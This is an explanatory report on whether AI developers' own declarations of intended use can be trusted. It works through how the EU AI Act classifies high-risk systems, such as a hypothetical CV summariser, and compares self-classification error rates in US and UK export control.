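# How reliable are developers' own declarations of a model's intended use?

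## What does a declaration of intended use say, and how can it be wrong?

A declaration of intended use is a product maker's statement of what the product is for. Regulators in many fields rely on such statements to decide which rules apply, and lawmakers have extended the practice to artificial intelligence. Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a system that sorts job applications is subject to heavy requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight, while a system that tidies up meeting notes is subject to few or none. The two systems can run on identical software. Which requirements apply depends largely on the use the developer states, so much of the oversight depends on developers stating it correctly.

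In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer sells a text-analysis product as an "office assistant". Its website shows people using it to summarise contracts, compare two versions of a report and draft replies to customers. A manager at a business customer pastes in two hundred CVs and a job description, asks for a ranking, and interviews the top ten. The developer never mentioned hiring. Yet the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, the Act's category for permitted systems with the heaviest duties.

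The case is plausible. In Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), 58% of the 1,500 US hiring managers surveyed said they use AI to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier. This is a vendor's survey, and it covers AI tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of those managers use a general assistant to screen applications, though some presumably do.

### The parties and their paperwork

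A declaration is a statement by the regulated party of a product's intended use, or of the legal category that follows from it. Intended use is the use a developer says a product is for. EU law uses the term "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. An official who wants to know the intended purpose of the office assistant therefore reads what the company wrote about it, and does not have to find out what its founders privately hoped for.

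The same article defines the provider as the party that develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system in its own work. At first, then, the software company is the provider and the employer with the two hundred CVs is the deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm note, warns that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. The manager may have given the employer those duties in this way.

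Few companies that sell office assistants train their own models, so a third party is probably involved. Most would build on a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks and so has no single built-in use, such as the large language models of OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer of that model also declares its intended uses, and these may not match the ones declared by the company that sells the assistant.

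These declarations take several forms. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. It describes how the model works, how it performed in tests, and which uses the developer intends or advises against. It is mostly descriptive, and a customer can ignore it without breaking any agreement. A usage policy sets conditions for customers, mainly by listing what they may not do and leaving the rest open. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for instance, has prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk use cases, and guidelines for some other uses such as consumer chatbots.

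Marketing is also a declaration of intended use, because EU law counts sales material as evidence of intended purpose. It is the form of declaration most likely to contradict the others. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for human resources and recruitment. It doubts that such a provider can avoid the high-risk category by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

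Finally, a registration entry is a record of a product and its use that a developer files, usually with a public authority but sometimes with a supplier. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that the company once required developers to register the applications they built on its models. In November 2022, it replaced that requirement with automated and manual monitoring for violations. The changelog doesn't explain why, and one company's decision doesn't prove that registration fails.

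A use can comply with one of these documents and still fall in a heavily regulated category. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in employment without human review. The manager in the example looked at the ranking before calling anyone, so a human arguably reviewed it (though OpenAI also forbids classifying people by their personal traits, which might rule out ranking applicants). According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft examples treat a tool for ranking candidates as high-risk under EU law if its rankings are the primary input to the decision. That includes cases where someone glances down the list and takes the top ten.

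### Four questions inside the word "reliable"

Someone who asks whether the office assistant's declaration is reliable could be asking any of these:

- Intent: does the declaration state what the developer really intends?
- Category: does it put the product in the correct legal category?
- Prediction: does it predict what users will do?
- Commitment: does it bind the developer to anything?

If the company built the product for contracts and reports and has no plans to sell it to recruiters, the declaration is accurate about intent. Evidence of that intent would come from the company's sales targets, customer lists and feature requests, which outsiders rarely see.

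A sincere company can get its system's category wrong, because the category depends on a rule. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses. On that reading, the office assistant may belong in the high-risk category even though nobody at the company considered hiring. The draft is not binding. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the clarity it brings, but says it is unsettled whether a provider's own characterisation is enough.

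The declaration has already failed as a prediction, since at least one customer uses the product to rank applicants. This failure doesn't show whether the company was honest, but it may reflect a lack of diligence. EU law uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have expected from ordinary human behaviour. A product that compares texts will attract people who have many texts to compare, and CVs are an obvious example.

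People most often overlook whether a declaration commits the developer to do anything, for example when a customer uploads two hundred CVs to a model whose terms say "not for recruitment". The large developers' usage policies mainly place obligations on the customer. Anthropic says it "may" warn a suspected violator or limit, suspend or end access, and OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access. These terms allow the companies to act but don't require them to. The policies also change. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a yearly revision in response to its models' new capabilities, and OpenAI's changelog has fourteen dated entries between February 2021 and October 2026. An auditor who wants to hold a developer to its policy therefore has to establish which version was in force at the time.

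The four answers can differ in other ways. A company that secretly courts recruiters, but declares its product high-risk and does the required work, has put it in the right category, whatever its reasons. A company that blocks every upload that looks like a CV has made a strong commitment, and its declaration will predict use rather well because the company has made it true. This matters for policy because declarations don't have to be good forecasts if the companies making them have to enforce them.

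### Ways of being wrong

The same wrong declaration can have different causes, and a regulator who can't tell them apart is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

The simplest error is an honest misreading of the rules, in which the company wrongly concluded that a general office tool has nothing to do with employment. Fines do little to prevent this, since the company already believed it was complying. Clearer rules, worked examples and somewhere to ask questions do more. The Commission's draft guidelines are an attempt to provide these, and they refer providers in doubt to a service desk and to the national authorities.

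Deliberate under-declaration means declaring a less regulated category than the one the company knows to be correct. For example, its salespeople might pitch the product to recruitment agencies while its documentation describes using it for contracts. Better guidance would only help such a company word its documents more carefully. A real chance of getting caught, with a penalty larger than the saving, would deter it.

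A declaration can also stay within the letter of the law while defeating its purpose, which is neither honest error nor fraud. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) borrows the word "avoision" for this conduct and looks for ways the AI Act allows it. Providers can be "unimaginative about downstream use cases", because a narrow stated purpose leaves them less to test, and their duties can pass to a customer who goes beyond it. They can also present a product for schools as a general-purpose model that is useful in education, among other things. The paper argues from incentives and from precedents in other fields, and acknowledges that few cases under the Act have been documented so far. If the paper is right about the incentives, penalties won't deter these providers either, because they break no rule, and the rule itself has to be rewritten.

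A company can also over-declare, meaning that it declares a higher risk than the intended use warrants. For example, a nervous company might declare the office assistant high-risk even though it has excluded hiring everywhere and blocks it in the software. Over-declaring a single product does little harm, but the company pays for work that protects no one, and if many companies do the same, officials spend their time reviewing files on low-risk uses such as meeting notes. Over-declaration also tends to rise with the penalties for under-declaration, because cautious lawyers will advise the safer category. Narrower categories and quick official rulings would reduce it.

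Drift is different from all of these because the declaration was true when the company made it. Customers then found new uses, or the company added a feature for comparing many documents at once, and two years later a third of the traffic was CVs. No check at the time of sale could have caught this. The only remedies are later observation, a duty to renew the declaration, or a rule that makes whoever changed the use responsible for it.

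Apart from over-declaration, the different kinds of wrong declaration look the same from outside. In each case, for example, a product is sold as an office assistant and used to rank applicants. If an audit finds that one declaration in five is wrong, a regulator can't tell from that figure alone whether to publish better guidance or hire investigators. The direction of the errors helps somewhat, because confused developers should err both ways, while dishonest ones err only towards the lighter category. The test is imperfect, since honest developers also tend to resolve their doubts in their own favour.

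### Why lawmakers took the maker's word

Sorting products by intended purpose is much older than the AI Act. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace it to European product-safety law and give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. Manufacturers must follow different technical standards for fabric intended for roads and fabric intended for dams. The danger depends on where the fabric is used, so a single standard would be too strict for roads or too lax for dams.

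The same reasoning applies to software that judges people. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long employees stay in a job. Even if the predictions are accurate, an employer may go wrong by reading a low score as a sign of poor diligence and rejecting the applicant. Evidence that supports one use of an output need not support another, so somebody has to name the use before anyone can test for it. The maker is the natural choice because it knows the design and can run tests before the first sale. In the draft of the Act that Boine and Rolnick studied, testing did not have to go beyond what the intended purpose required. This spares companies pointless work, but it also lets them test less by declaring less.

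In ordinary commerce, a seller can be held to a stated purpose. Boine and Rolnick recount how a French court cancelled the sale of a pony six months after the purchase because the animal was two centimetres taller than advertised. That would hardly matter to most buyers, but the seller had sold this pony for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them. The purpose was part of the bargain, which committed the seller to it and gave the buyer good reason to complain. A rejected job applicant is in a weaker position, because the applicant bought nothing from the maker of the office assistant and will probably never learn that the employer used it.

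A declaration of intended use works best when the design keeps the range of uses small. A geotextile can go into a road or a dam, but in either place it reinforces or drains the ground. A general-purpose model has no such limit. Boine and Rolnick point out that this problem was visible before the AI Act was proposed, because OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its first draft. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Intended purpose becomes relevant again when someone builds a product on the model.

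*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains that a general-purpose model has no single task to be tested against. When a system is built for one task, developers train it on examples of that task, and evaluators can hold back some examples with known answers and count the errors. But people use the same general-purpose model to assess job applicants, write children's stories and check computer code, each with its own dangers, and those who later adapt a model don't have to tell its builders what they are adapting it for. This makes the old assumption that the maker knows best what the product is for much weaker.

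Unlike a fabric manufacturer, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can observe how people use it. Anthropic's latest policy revision draws on misuse it observed over the previous year, including networks of fake accounts that customers ran with its model. Such a developer may be poor at foreseeing use but quite good at finding out about it afterwards. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download loses most of this ability.

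### Where the evidence is

There is little direct evidence on AI declarations. According to the Commission, lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment to December 2027, so few companies have yet had to defend a classification. Other fields have relied on self-declaration for much longer, and evidence from them bears on different questions.

Export control is the best test of whether a declaration gets the category right. An exporter decides which entry on a control list covers its goods, and because the goods are physical and don't change, an official can classify them again and compare. Drugs are the best test of prediction, because the label gives the approved use, doctors may prescribe for other uses, and prescription records show what they did. Dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm, tests how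 well the declarer can predict. A scientist has to judge what strangers might do with a result that may not exist yet, much as the developer of a general-purpose model does. None of these fields shows intent clearly, and investigators mostly reconstruct it from internal documents after something has gone wrong. Commitment depends less on the declarer than on the law behind the declaration, so for AI the place to start is how the EU's AI Act treats a provider's statements.

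## How does the EU AI Act turn a provider's statement into a legal category?

The AI Act's high-risk category is mostly a list of uses. A provider finds out whether its system belongs there by comparing the list with its own account of what the system is for. Suppose a small company has built a tool on another developer's language model. The tool reads a CV and writes a half-page summary. The company is choosing between three descriptions for its website and manual:

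- The screening pitch: "Summarises every application and rates it against your job advert."
- The formatting pitch: "Puts every CV into the same half-page layout, so your recruiters can read them faster."
- The general pitch: "Summarises any document", with contracts, reports and minutes as examples and no mention of hiring.

The company's legal position would be very different across the three cases, even though the software could be the same. A language model that can summarise a CV can usually rate it too.

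### Where officials look for the purpose

Under Article 3(12), officials determine a system's intended purpose from the provider's own materials. The technical documentation should be the most detailed of these, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, lists the duty to write it among the requirements for high-risk systems. A company that describes its tool in general terms and decides it isn't high-risk may never write this documentation. Officials would then have to rely on the website, brochures and whatever the sales team sent to customers. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 add contracts, terms of service and usage policies to these sources.

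Neither actual use nor human involvement affects the classification at this stage. According to the European Commission's draft, the provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A recruiter who makes the final decision doesn't change what the tool is for, and high-risk systems require human oversight anyway, so adding "a person always decides" to the screening pitch wouldn't change the tool's classification.

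### Two routes into the high-risk category

Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. First, the provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product, or the system must itself be such a product. Second, the law must require an outside body to assess the product.

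The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the regulation, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The preamble adds that the provider determines this purpose. Systems that only make a product more convenient or efficient don't qualify.

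On its own, this change would let manufacturers escape the category by relabelling their products. But the law also counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, regardless of its label. Software that assigns lifts to floors to shorten queues is meant for convenience, but it is a safety component if a fault could move the lift while the doors are open. An engineer can check whether that could happen by examining the lift.

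The CV tool isn't part of a regulated product, so it can only be high-risk under Article 6(2), which refers to a list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and names specific uses within each. Almost every entry applies to systems "intended to be used" for something, and the European Commission's draft equates this phrase with the purpose the provider has defined. If that purpose includes none of the listed uses, the system can't be high-risk by this route.

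The draft illustrates this with credit scoring. A system for scoring individuals is on the high-risk list, but one that judges companies' creditworthiness from their accounts and balance sheets is not high-risk, as long as the provider doesn't intend it to evaluate personal finances.

For recruitment, the list covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The screening pitch matches this almost word for word. The formatting pitch is probably covered too, because its stated users are recruiters and it is hard to summarise an application without analysing it, even though the pitch doesn't mention evaluating anyone. The general pitch doesn't mention recruitment, so on a literal reading the list doesn't cover it.

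### How a provider exempts its own system

A listed use doesn't settle the matter, because Article 6(3) allows the provider to take its system back out of the category. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider also has to show that it intends the system for at least one of these tasks:

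- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a draft;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (for example, checking whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern);
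- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing the files.

The examples come from the Act's preamble. The provider decides whether a condition applies, and no authority has to agree before the product goes on sale.

A provider that describes its tool as a formatter can reasonably claim the exemption, because putting CVs into a standard layout looks like a procedural or preparatory task. But a summary determines what the recruiter sees. If the tool leaves out a foreign qualification or the explanation for a career break, the recruiter may reject the applicant without opening the CV. In a similar case, where a preparatory function is linked to a high-risk system, the European Commission's draft lets the function keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A summary that recruiters read instead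 of the CV would have trouble meeting that standard.

Under the draft, a company also couldn't keep the exemption by splitting a system into separate products. Suppose the company sold the formatter and a module that sorts the summaries separately. If the modules together influence who gets an interview, the Commission would classify them as a single system, and the formatter would lose its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

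A listed system is always high-risk if it profiles natural persons, however the provider describes it. The Act borrows its definition from EU data protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The system in the screening pitch is clearly high-risk on this ground, since rating applicants against a job advert evaluates how they would perform in the job.

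The claim that the software only formats CVs depends on what it writes. "Five years as a ward nurse" repeats a fact from the CV, while "an experienced and dependable nurse" arguably evaluates the applicant. The four conditions for exemption all concern what the provider intends, but the profiling exception concerns what the system does, which an official could check by running fifty CVs through the tool and reading the results. It is less clear what happens if the tool produces only neutral summaries by default but will rate an applicant when a recruiter asks.

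### The written assessment and the public entry

A provider that exempts its system must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and hand it over if a national authority asks (Article 6(4)). It must also register itself and the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)).

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration duty for exempted systems, which would have left only a document in the provider's files. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty, and wrote in the preamble that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they shortened the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system, though they still have to give the intended purpose and the condition they rely on.

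For the formatting pitch, the provider might therefore state in the public entry that the tool summarises CVs for recruiters and that the company considers this a preparatory task. It would not have to explain there why it thinks the summaries have no material influence on who gets an interview. An outsider would need that reasoning to challenge the exemption, but it now appears only in a document available to authorities on request, not to the public. The change saves a provider very little work, since it has to write the reasoning down anyway.

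The three pitches lead to quite different paperwork:

| | Screening pitch | Formatting pitch | General pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's conclusion | High-risk | Listed use, but exempt | Not a listed use |
| Work before sale | Full requirements, which the company checks itself | A written assessment | None under these rules |
| EU database | Full entry, with instructions for use and a declaration of conformity | Short entry, naming the condition for exemption | No entry |

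Even when a provider says its system is for screening job applicants, the Act doesn't require an outside examiner. Article 43(2) provides for "internal control" of recruitment systems, meaning that the provider checks its own compliance and signs the declaration. But the provider does have to produce a file that somebody could later inspect.

A company that says its tool is for recruiters, but argues that the tool is harmless, is listed in a database where officials look for doubtful exemptions. It can stay out of the database by describing the tool in general terms and avoiding the word "recruiter". This seems to me the weakest point in the design, because it gives providers a reason to be vague.

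### When an authority disagrees

Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If the evaluation confirms this, the authority orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline.

The article provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements. A company that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore has to do little more than the work it should have done at the start. To fine a company that complies once caught, the authority has to prove a motive, and the company usually holds the evidence.

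As worded, Article 80 covers only systems that the provider exempted under Article 6(3). A company using the general pitch never claimed an exemption, because it never accepted that its tool was on the list. An authority could still use the procedure for systems that present a risk (Article 79), order the company to register (Article 83), or fine it for neglecting a high-risk provider's duties. But it would first have to notice the product without the help of a database entry.

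Complaints could help, since Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the authority. Rejected applicants are the obvious people to do so, and Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation when an employer's decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system. But an employer that believes its summariser is an ordinary office tool won't offer an explanation, so a wrong classification can keep applicants from getting the evidence that would reveal it.

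The maximum fines are in Article 99, and Osborne Clarke's text gives the amounts:

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breach of a high-risk provider's duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If the company behind the CV tool has a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine for neglecting its duties as a provider is €300,000. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Whether such fines deter companies depends partly on the chance of detection.

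These tiers fit false declarations only loosely. The fine for misleading information applies to replies to a request, so it would cover a dishonest assessment that the company hands over when asked, but it may not cover a dishonest entry in the database. The tiers also omit the duty to register an exempted system. Member states have to fill such gaps with their own penalties.

The 2026 amendments largely close these gaps for providers that build a system on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. The European Parliament and Council made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of these systems, except in some fields such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and fine the provider up to the €15 million or 3% level for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. The small company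 in the example answers to a national authority because it built its summariser on someone else's model, whereas a large model developer selling the same tool on its own model would answer to the AI Office.

### The dispute over paragraph 12

In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to address systems that providers present broadly. Such a system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Otherwise, its intended purpose is deemed to include those uses, "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

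A disclaimer isn't enough if the rest of the material contradicts it. The provider has to describe any limits clearly and concretely, and in the same way in every document. For the CV tool, this splits the general pitch into three cases:

- The company advertises a summariser for "any document" and never mentions hiring. The draft treats the tool as high-risk, because CVs are documents and recruiters will foreseeably upload them.
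- The website, manual and contract all state that customers must not use the tool to assess job applicants. The tool stays outside the category.
- The terms of service exclude recruitment, but the website carries a testimonial from a recruitment agency. The exclusion fails and the tool is high-risk.

Providers of general-purpose software have a serious objection to the draft, which gives foreseeability as a reason to count a use as intended. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends and specifies, and a company that says nothing about hiring has not specified it as a use. The draft itself explains, two paragraphs earlier, that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

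The Act's structure lends some support to the objection. Article 25 makes a customer responsible as a provider if it changes the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that the system becomes high-risk. Lawmakers evidently expected some general-purpose systems to start outside that category. There is also a practical worry, since a company selling a document summariser would have to go through all eight areas of Annex III and exclude each listed use, or accept duties designed for hiring software.

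The best defence of paragraph 12 is that it starts with what the provider has said, and only then considers what the system can do. "Any document" states a very broad purpose. The company benefits from that breadth when a recruiter reads its website and buys a subscription, so it can hardly claim that recruitment was not part of the purpose. Under the draft, a provider can also easily avoid this reading by excluding hiring in a sentence or two, repeated consistently. Customers who ignore the exclusion may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25, so the draft does not make that article redundant. Without some rule of this kind, providers could reduce their obligations by describing their systems vaguely.

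This reply is convincing for a product sold as suitable for everything. It is weaker for a product that the provider presents as a tool for contracts and reports, since the provider may not have mentioned hiring only because nobody thought of it. It is a matter of judgement how broad a presentation must be for paragraph 12 to apply, and the draft includes no threshold.

The opposite criticism, that paragraph 12 demands too little, also deserves attention. The paragraph requires the provider to describe the tool's limits but not to enforce them. If a company's paperwork is consistent, its tool stays outside the high-risk category even if it can still summarise and rate CVs.

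The 2026 amendments make such an exclusion more valuable to providers. When a customer takes over a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, the original provider normally has to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. But the European Parliament and Council kept an exception for providers that have clearly specified that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that uses the summariser for hiring despite the exclusion could then be responsible for testing a system whose maker has no duty to tell it anything about that system. It remains unclear whether pasting in some CVs is enough to change a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

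Providers can't yet rely on paragraph 12. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May. No final version appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the May draft is the latest guide to the Commission's thinking. Even a final version would not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

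### What has been postponed and what already applies

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that launches its CV tool with the screening pitch in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. This exemption may not last long for software that changes every few months.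 It is harder to say what would happen if a company launched with the general pitch, left the software unchanged and switched to the screening pitch in 2028.

One part of the same regulation has applied since 2 December 2026, and it treats the provider's statement differently. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and the system's design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification.

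Under this rule, the provider of an image generator can't comply just by forbidding nude pictures of real people in its terms of service. It needs measures that work, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. An investigator can test compliance by trying to make the system produce the banned images. Violations carry the highest maximum fine in the Act.

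Foreseeable misuse has a much smaller role in the rules for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of such misuse, but only if their system is classified as high-risk. A company that has avoided this classification for its summariser by excluding recruitment from its stated uses has no duty under that article to consider what happens when recruiters use it anyway.

Lawmakers could not simply copy the image ban into the rules on hiring. Nobody has a legitimate reason to make intimate images of a person without their consent, so a provider can block them without losing honest customers. But ranking CVs is lawful, many customers want it, and nearly every general-purpose language model can do it. If foreseeable capability were enough to make a system high-risk, the category would include almost every AI office assistant on the market. A narrower rule might require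 providers that exclude recruitment to take reasonable steps to block or detect it, so that officials could test the exclusion instead of only reading it in a manual.

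## How often do exporters get it wrong when they classify their own goods?

There doesn't seem to be a well-established error rate for exporters' own classifications, even though governments have relied on them for decades and officials can check them against the goods. British inspectors found significant errors in 18% of the inspections they graded in 2025, and Canadian customs officers found wrong codes on more than a fifth of the goods they checked. These figures suggest that mistakes are common, but neither measures the error rate among exporters in general.

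### How an exporter classifies a product

Suppose an American company makes thermal cameras for finding heat leaks in buildings, and a distributor in Malaysia orders two hundred. Soldiers also use thermal cameras, so the company has to find out whether it needs an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of such "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

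The company starts with the Commerce Control List, the bureau's catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number. As BIS's *Classify your item* explains, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter after it gives the product group, and the last three digits identify the entry. For example, 6A993 covers certain thermal cameras. The entries mostly describe what a product is and how it performs, so the company compares them with the camera's specifications. The company's intended customers, building surveyors, make little difference at this step.

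An exporter can get the code from the manufacturer, work it out alone or ask BIS for an official ruling. Working it out takes technical understanding of the product and some familiarity with the list. If no entry fits, the product is labelled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters can usually ship EAR99 goods without a licence, but they may need one if the destination, user or use is restricted.

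The company therefore also has to know who will use the cameras and for what. For this it relies largely on what the buyer says, often in a signed statement. An engineer can check the classification by comparing a camera with the list, but inspecting the camera won't show whether the buyer's statement is true.

Purpose does enter the classification in one place, because some entries cover parts "specially designed" for other products. Even then, officials can confirm that a part is not specially designed without finding out what the designer intended. Under BIS regulations, when an exporter asks for this confirmation, they compare the part's form, fit and performance with those of a part that the definition already excludes. The Commerce, State and Defense departments review the request and have to agree.

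In January 2025, BIS took a similar approach to AI models in a paragraph it added to the same regulation. A developer could ask for confirmation that a model fell outside a new control because its training had used too little computation. The threshold was the computation needed to match the most capable model already published. A developer could be wrong about that figure, but the answer didn't depend on the model's intended use.

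### What official rulings could reveal

Most exports leave without an official checking how the exporter classified them. In *Export Controls*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Calvaresi-Barr (2007) reported that licences covered only 1.5% of listed dual-use exports by value in 2005. Exporters shipped 99.98% of EAR99 items without a licence. Both figures exclude exports to Canada, and they are old, but they give a sense of scale. Many of the unlicensed shipments did not need a licence, but in each case the exporter made that decision.

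It should be possible to calculate the missing error rate from the official rulings. An exporter that requests a ruling has to recommend a classification and give reasons, or explain why it can't. BIS then issues its own classification. If the bureau compared the two across a few thousand requests, it could find out how often exporters were wrong and whether their errors tended towards less strictly controlled categories, which would help distinguish confusion from dishonesty.

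BIS doesn't appear to publish this comparison. A writer at Export Law Blog, discussing the bureau's licensing data for 2014, wished for similar data on classification requests. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report on the bureau's workload, gives only the number of requests, which fell from 5,577 in 2013 to 3,700 in 2023. Licence applications rose by 53% over the same period. Exporters may have made fewer classification requests because they became more confident in their own judgement, or because they found the process too slow. In 2002 GAO found that the bureau took a median of 39 days to complete requests that were supposed to take 14.

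The overturn rate would be hard to interpret even if BIS released it. Some exporters ask BIS for a classification because the case is difficult, which would make the rate higher than it is for ordinary goods. Others may avoid asking because they suspect they won't like the answer, and their classifications wouldn't be counted.

Officials also make mistakes. Calvaresi-Barr described a case in which Commerce ruled that explosive-detection devices came under its own, lighter controls when they belonged under the State Department's arms controls. In another, investigators searched premises because Commerce had determined that some missile-related equipment needed a licence, but Commerce then decided it didn't. The State Department gave conflicting advice on an exemption for arms exports to Canada, so some exporters used the exemption while others applied for licences for the same item. An auditor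 who counted disagreements between exporters and officials would have recorded some of these as exporters' errors.

GAO recommended that BIS revise its guidance on classification requests and consider requiring information on a product's origins and applications. BIS decided not to revise the guidance, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

Language models may soon make it easier to check exporters' classifications. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested them on the task in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*. It describes the preliminary results as promising but wants tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of products. It proposes that BIS use such models to free up staff. The bureau could also use them to reclassify a large random sample of past exports and send the cases where the model and the exporter disagree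 to human experts. This would give a closer estimate of the true error rate than anything now available.

### What British inspectors find

The United Kingdom publishes better data, but on a slightly different question. An open general licence lets exporters send certain goods to certain destinations on certain conditions. A company registers online and then judges for itself whether each shipment qualifies. An open individual licence also covers many shipments, but officials write it for one company, and it usually lasts five years. Officials from the Export Control Joint Unit later inspect the records of companies that hold either kind of licence, and of some companies that hold other kinds.

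The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines four grades and gives the results for three kinds of inspection:

| Grade | What the inspector found | First checks (78) | Routine checks (224) | Revisits (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | All documents fully in order | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| Generally compliant | Minor errors, such as typing mistakes | 22% | 27% | 15% |
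| Not fully compliant | Repeated minor errors, a substantive error in one of several shipments, or the wrong licence quoted when the exporter held another that covered the export | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Non-compliant | Significant errors, such as misuse of a licence, goods or destinations it didn't permit, or a missing permission or undertaking | 24% | 18% | 8% |

Nearly half of the companies checked for the first time received one of the two lowest grades. These companies had already accepted that their goods were controlled and had obtained a licence, so they would probably do better than exporters who had never considered whether their goods were controlled.

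It would be a mistake, however, to conclude that 24% of new licence holders misclassify their goods. The inspectors check every condition of the licence, and the UK government groups the reasons for non-compliance into five categories:

- the exporter had no valid undertaking (a signed promise, typically from the recipient);
- the licence didn't permit the destination;
- the licence didn't permit the goods;
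- the exporter lacked an approval from the Ministry of Defence;
- the exporter had no valid licence in place.

The third reason looks most like a classification error, and the fifth could result from one. The others can apply to a company that has classified all its goods correctly. The government doesn't publish the number of cases for each reason, so the share due to misclassification is unknown.

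The percentages also count inspections, whereas a classification error rate would count products or shipments. Suppose a company gets each shipment right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. If an inspector examines 50 shipments, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A company can therefore receive a poor grade with a fairly low error rate, especially if it ships a lot.

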